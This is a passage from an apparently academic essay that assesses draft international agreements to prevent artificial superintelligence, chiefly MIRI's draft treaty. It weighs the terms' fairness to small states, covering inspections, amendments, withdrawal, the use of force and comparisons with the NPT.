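Smaller states have joined looser arrangements led by one power or the other. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls it a treaty, but the aims listed in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) are cooperation and beneficial, safe and fair AI, not limits on development. The United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration in November on protecting supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*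 (2026) notes that the declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty but has no privileged class of parties.

These signatures are weak evidence of whether smaller states would accept limits on AI. A government might join the Shanghai body to get cheap technology, or to have a seat if members later write stricter rules. Many governments have had no such seat. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. Smaller governments seem to have said little in public about the researchers' drafts, which no great power has taken up.

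### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary, which MIRI condenses in a *Summary*. The drafters call their numbers best guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

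Article I of the draft forbids every party to develop artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, so the draft also limits training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters. Parties may not allow any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The cap is strict, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

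The draft also requires any group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners may keep their chips and continue running existing AI models.

All these limits apply to the United States and China as well as to Zambia, but only the United States and China sit on the Executive Council that runs the agreement. The Council can admit others, though MIRI says it may "perhaps ultimately" consist of the original two. It acts by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the technical body that manages the agreement day to day.

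This gives the two states several powers over the rest:

- **Training.** A run that needs approval, in any party's territory, cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector on the site have both agreed in writing.
- **Inspections.** Any party may ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, but the Council must approve it by consensus. The United States and China can therefore each block an inspection of their own sites.
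- **Information.** The technical body must pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing.
- **Disputes.** The Council decides whether a party has broken the rules, apparently by consensus too, so neither member could be found in violation without its own vote.
- **Amendments.** The Council alone can amend the agreement, and its amendments take effect as soon as its members agree. Other parties may send in recommendations and attend a review conference every three years.

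Other parties are guaranteed a place in the division that defines which research to restrict, although a Council member can veto the division's decisions. They also pay nothing towards the regular budget, which the Council's members fund.

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that it reflects where power over AI already lies and can act quickly. They would consider adding states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands might qualify, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the NPT. Taiwan would then take on a party's duties but have no obvious route to a Council seat.

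### Outsiders, force and leaving

Parties must normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to states that don't join. Under a less conspicuous clause, parties also need the technical body's authorisation to sell these states other advanced chips, including most of the processors in phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent computing power from data centres in member states, but Scher and colleagues suggest ending that too if necessary.

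Article XII allows "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. Sanctions and other peaceful measures must come first, except in emergencies. The acting state must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop when the threat has ended, and it may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate or impose sanctions. A small state that joined would be promising in advance not to punish a great power for bombing a neighbour's data centre, provided the attack met these conditions. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker that sat on the Council could presumably block an adverse finding.

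The agreement has no end date. A party may leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording also used in the NPT. But during those twelve months it must destroy its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment or send them to a place the Council approves, and it could still face Protective Actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues write that "the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal".

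### A version with more votes

An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has nearly the same limits on training and chips, and the same rules on outsiders, force and withdrawal, but its governance is very different. Every party has one vote in a conference that sets policy and elects ten of the fifteen members of an executive council. The UN Security Council's five permanent members hold the other five seats, without a veto. An international agency approves training runs, rather than American and Chinese inspectors, and it keeps what it learns about them confidential unless it finds a violation.

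| | NPT | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Draft from If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hold back | All but five states | Everyone | Everyone |
| Whom inspectors must be able to check | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Everyone, but the United States and China can each block short-notice inspections | Everyone, with short-notice inspections by majority vote |
| Who can amend | A majority that includes the five, and only for states that ratify | The United States and China | All parties, each with a veto |
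| Notice for leaving | Three months | Twelve months, with loss of large chip groups | Twelve months, with loss of large chip groups |

A small state's veto over amendments does not cover the training limits, because they count as technical details that a majority of the council can change. The state could block a new voting rule but not a tenfold cut in the amount of training it may do without permission. Still, it could help elect the council and might sometimes sit on it.

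### Equal limits and unequal control

The NPT is mostly like a town that exempts two drivers from its speed limit. The limit is unequal, but the other drivers know what it is. The draft by Scher and colleagues has equal limits but unequal control, like a town where the speed limit applies to everyone but the same two drivers set it, patrol the roads and decide who gets a permit to exceed it.

Equal limits give smaller states some protection. If the United States and China lowered the training limit to hurt a rising competitor, they would have to obey the new limit too. Their rivalry also helps, since either can block a change that favours the other. But both protections weaken when the two decide individual cases. An inspector who refuses to approve a Kenyan hospital's model gives up nothing at home, and neither power has much reason to veto a rule that benefits both. On Pettit's account,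 this kind of discretion is closer to domination than anything in the NPT, even though the draft removes the NPT's most conspicuous inequality.

Equal limits would still leave states in unequal positions. Companies could keep running models they had trained before the ban, but nobody else would be allowed to train models on the same scale. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations in mid-2025, and American and Chinese companies have since trained much stronger ones. The agreement's start date would therefore work somewhat like the NPT's cutoff date of 1 January 1967. Smaller states could rent many of these models or download some, but no article obliges anyone to supply them.

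Other proposals would keep the limits unequal. "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls for governments to track advanced chips, stop smuggling and protect powerful models from theft. Its non-proliferation section is about keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. The leading states would keep developing AI in competition with one another, and the threat of sabotage by rivals would discourage any of them from trying to dominate the rest.

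The paper proposes no treaty that ordinary small states would have to ratify, and it does not treat them as rogues. But a treaty built on its approach could easily resemble the NPT, with a few states building advanced AI and the rest promising to forgo the means to build it. Smaller states would be less exposed to intrusive inspections than under MIRI's draft, but they would get less in return, because the agreement would not restrain the states whose AI is most likely to endanger them.

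### A small state with no chip factories

Imagine a country of five million people that makes no chips and has no leading AI company. It owns one data centre with a thousand H100s, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, which its hospitals and tax office use. Its main university wants to train a model in the national language, using 5 × 10²² operations. The data centre could train it in about fourteen hours. Suppose the United States and China have brought MIRI's draft into force and invited the country to join.

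Whether the offer comes with a threat depends on what the country would lose by refusing. Nobody owes it new AI chips, so a refusal to sell looks like the expired fuel contract. The United States already restricts sales of AI chips to dozens of countries without asking them to sign anything. But the draft lets two powers keep their own goods and also requires every other party to refuse to sell, including companies that would be glad to. The parties making the offer have therefore removed the alternatives to it, as Zimmerman's employer did by keeping the islander from building a boat.

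The coalition could defend this for chips that might train dangerous AI, since a supplier may reasonably insist that nobody use its goods to endanger others. The defence is much weaker for phone and laptop processors. The technical body might authorise those sales freely, but if it blocked them to make the country sign, it would be attaching an unrelated demand to goods that pose little danger.

The data centre is a separate matter because the country already owns it. Suppose the country stayed out of the agreement and later trained a model there with 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft assumes that unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so another state might claim that Article XII allowed it to bomb the data centre. Yet Scher and colleagues chose the 10²⁴ limit because they expected models of that size to be safe with the methods of 2025. Although they intend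 force only as a last resort, the country could be attacked over a training run that they would not have expected to be dangerous.

Under Wertheimer's test, a warning of such an attack would be a threat unless the country had endangered others and so lost its right not to be attacked. The draft relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence, which many lawyers think covers only an attack that has begun or is imminent. If they are right, Article 52 could void a ratification obtained by this threat, though one obtained by withholding chips would stand.

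Whether the country gains from the treaty depends heavily on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. Suppose the treaty would cut that to 2 per cent, whether or not this country joined, and that extinction is worth 0. All the figures except the 10 per cent are invented.

| | Value if there is no catastrophe | Chance of no catastrophe | Expected value |
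|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 10 | 90% | 9.0 |
| Joining, if the limits cost little | 9.5 | 98% | 9.3 |
| Joining, if the limits cost a lot | 8 | 98% | 7.8 |
| Staying out | 5 | 98% | 4.9 |

In both cases the country does best to join once the treaty exists. If the limits require it to give up little, it is better off than before, as in the example of the five neighbours who gave up nuclear weapons. If they require it to give up a lot, it would have preferred no one to propose the treaty, as with Gruber's losers. The break-even point is about 9.2, so at these odds the treaty benefits the country only if it gives up less than about 8 per cent of what it values. If the country thought the original risk was 30 per cent, it would gain even from the version that requires it to give up a lot.

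A country like this one would probably give up less than most. It was never going to train a leading model, and it could still use existing ones. It would mainly lose future benefits, such as medicines that better AI might have discovered, and those could be large. A country that had spent billions on becoming a regional AI centre would lose much more.

Leaving would be lawful but hard. The country would have to give up the data centre within a year and could not replace it, so its hospitals would depend on computers abroad, and the coalition could later cut off access to those. Losing chips it owned before joining would be a penalty for leaving, since a neighbour that had never joined could keep the chips it already owned. Other parties do need assurance that a departing state will not race to build superintelligence, but because of this penalty, the country's continued membership would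 be weak evidence that it still accepted the terms.

The country's greatest difficulty would be that it could not control later changes. An amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it. Under MIRI's draft, however, Washington and Beijing could cut the free training limit to a tenth of its original level, put the university's model in the banned category or change the Council's own powers, and the country would be bound immediately. By ratifying, it would consent to whatever those two governments later agreed, and it could refuse a change only by leaving.

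They would also decide when the ban ended. Scher and colleagues expect it might last for decades, until researchers can make superintelligence safe, but they leave open the exact conditions for ending it. Whoever lifts the ban may in effect choose who builds superintelligence first and on what terms others can use it. The country may have more at stake in that decision than in all the limits on its data centre, but no article in the draft gives it a vote or a share.

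### Whether a state may refuse

A serious objection to letting small states refuse is that if a superintelligence built in one country could kill people everywhere, each state's refusal affects all the others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. Companies could also move to any country that stayed out of the agreement. Christiano counts international security among the aims states are morally required to pursue, so a government would have no good excuse for hosting those companies for the tax revenue.

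The duty is less clear for a government that doubts the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most of the others presumably gave a lower figure. So a government that puts the risk at 2 per cent, unlike Christiano's irrational refuser, does not contradict the vast majority of scientific opinion. It could reasonably reject very burdensome limits. It would find it harder to justify refusing to register its chips, since few governments would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from anything else.

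The United States and China are badly placed to demand sacrifices from smaller states, because most of the companies creating the danger are theirs. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each sees the other as the problem. A small state could reasonably see both as the problem. If the two ought to stop endangering other countries, they cannot fairly demand concessions in return. Christiano objected to a rescuer who demanded a ruinous price from a drowning man, even though the rescuer had not put the man in danger, and his objection would apply more strongly to states that helped create the danger.

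The larger states could answer that they would lose more than anyone else under the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that its companies would be hurt. Many of the demands on smaller states are also needed to make the halt work. It would be useless if a company could move its chips to a country with no inspectors, so it is fair to require a small state to declare its data centres, and probably to let someone check what a large training run is for.

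That answer does not cover all the Council's powers. A neutral inspector could replace the American and Chinese ones without making the halt less effective, and the halt would be more effective if neither power could block an inspection of its own sites. The need for speed does not justify control over amendments either, because the draft already lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately for thirty days in an emergency.

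A better defence of these privileges is that neither power would join without them, which is probably true. Smaller states might then be wise to accept them, because a halt on bad terms could be much better than no halt. But this argument rests on the two powers' bargaining strength, so it gives a small state a reason to sign without showing that the terms are fair. It applies just as well to the vetoes of the five permanent members under the UN Charter.

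Smaller states' influence also depends on when they join the negotiations. MIRI describes one possible path in which the United States and China first negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. Other countries then join, and diplomats try to persuade those that hold out. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to attract nearly all other states "even if some are reluctant", with sanctions available where benefits do not persuade them. They also say the actual parties should negotiate the text. Smaller states that joined only after the main terms were settled would have less influence than the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee had over the NPT.

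### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Both drafts borrow from the NPT, but the comparison is misleading in several ways.

In 1968 five states already had nuclear weapons, and a treaty could not make them disarm. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence as the drafts define it, so a treaty can ask all states to accept the same restraint. Nye's defence of unequal possession started from the bomb's existence and the danger of abolishing it quickly. Supporters of a two-tier AI treaty could use this argument only if one side had already built a superintelligence.

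The leading states also have a different reason to hold back, because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten its makers too, whereas a bomb does not usually kill the government that owns it. Small states would therefore not have to offer their own restraint in return for the great powers' restraint, which is the exchange many non-nuclear states thought they were making under Article VI. This holds only if the great powers believe in the danger. A government that expects to control superintelligence may see it as an ordinary weapon and want to be the only one that has it.

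Regional security was one of the NPT's main benefits for many states. Zambia gained when South Africa gave up its bombs, whatever the United States and Russia did with theirs. With superintelligence, a small state's neighbours are rarely the main danger. Nearly all its benefit from an agreement would come from American and Chinese restraint, so it is more important that someone other than those two countries can check whether they are keeping their promises.

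Five countries, including South Africa, have built nuclear weapons while outside the NPT or on their way out of it, but the treaty still limits the rest. Scher and colleagues think that even one superintelligence would be comparable in danger to a large nuclear war, so an AI agreement could not tolerate a single successful holdout. India could wait outside the NPT for decades until the United States offered it better terms. A state that refused an AI agreement might face sanctions or sabotage much sooner. The more the other parties feared even one holdout, the less that state's eventual signature would show about what it wanted.

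Nuclear weapons are also easier to define. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and the material that inspectors count does not become more potent each year. According to research cited by Scher and colleagues, better methods cut the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, 4 × 10²² operations could train a model that once took 10²⁴. The draft restricts research to slow this down, but its authors expect some progress to continue, and the limits would have to tighten with it. A state that joined the NPT in 1970 knew what it was giving up, but one that joined an AI agreement would be accepting limits that would probably become stricter, so it would have even more reason to care who sets them.

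AI chips are also harder to replace than uranium. Most countries generate electricity without uranium, but AI chips increasingly serve hospitals, banks, schools and armies at once, and many of those uses have no obvious substitute for them. The NPT affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy. MIRI's draft mentions access to AI's benefits in its preamble and makes it easy for parties to sell chips to each other, but gives no party a right to either. Many states joined the NPT to get reactors, and then fuel suppliers changed their terms in 1978. A small state that joined an AI agreement for access to chips and models would have even less treaty text to rely on if its suppliers did the same.
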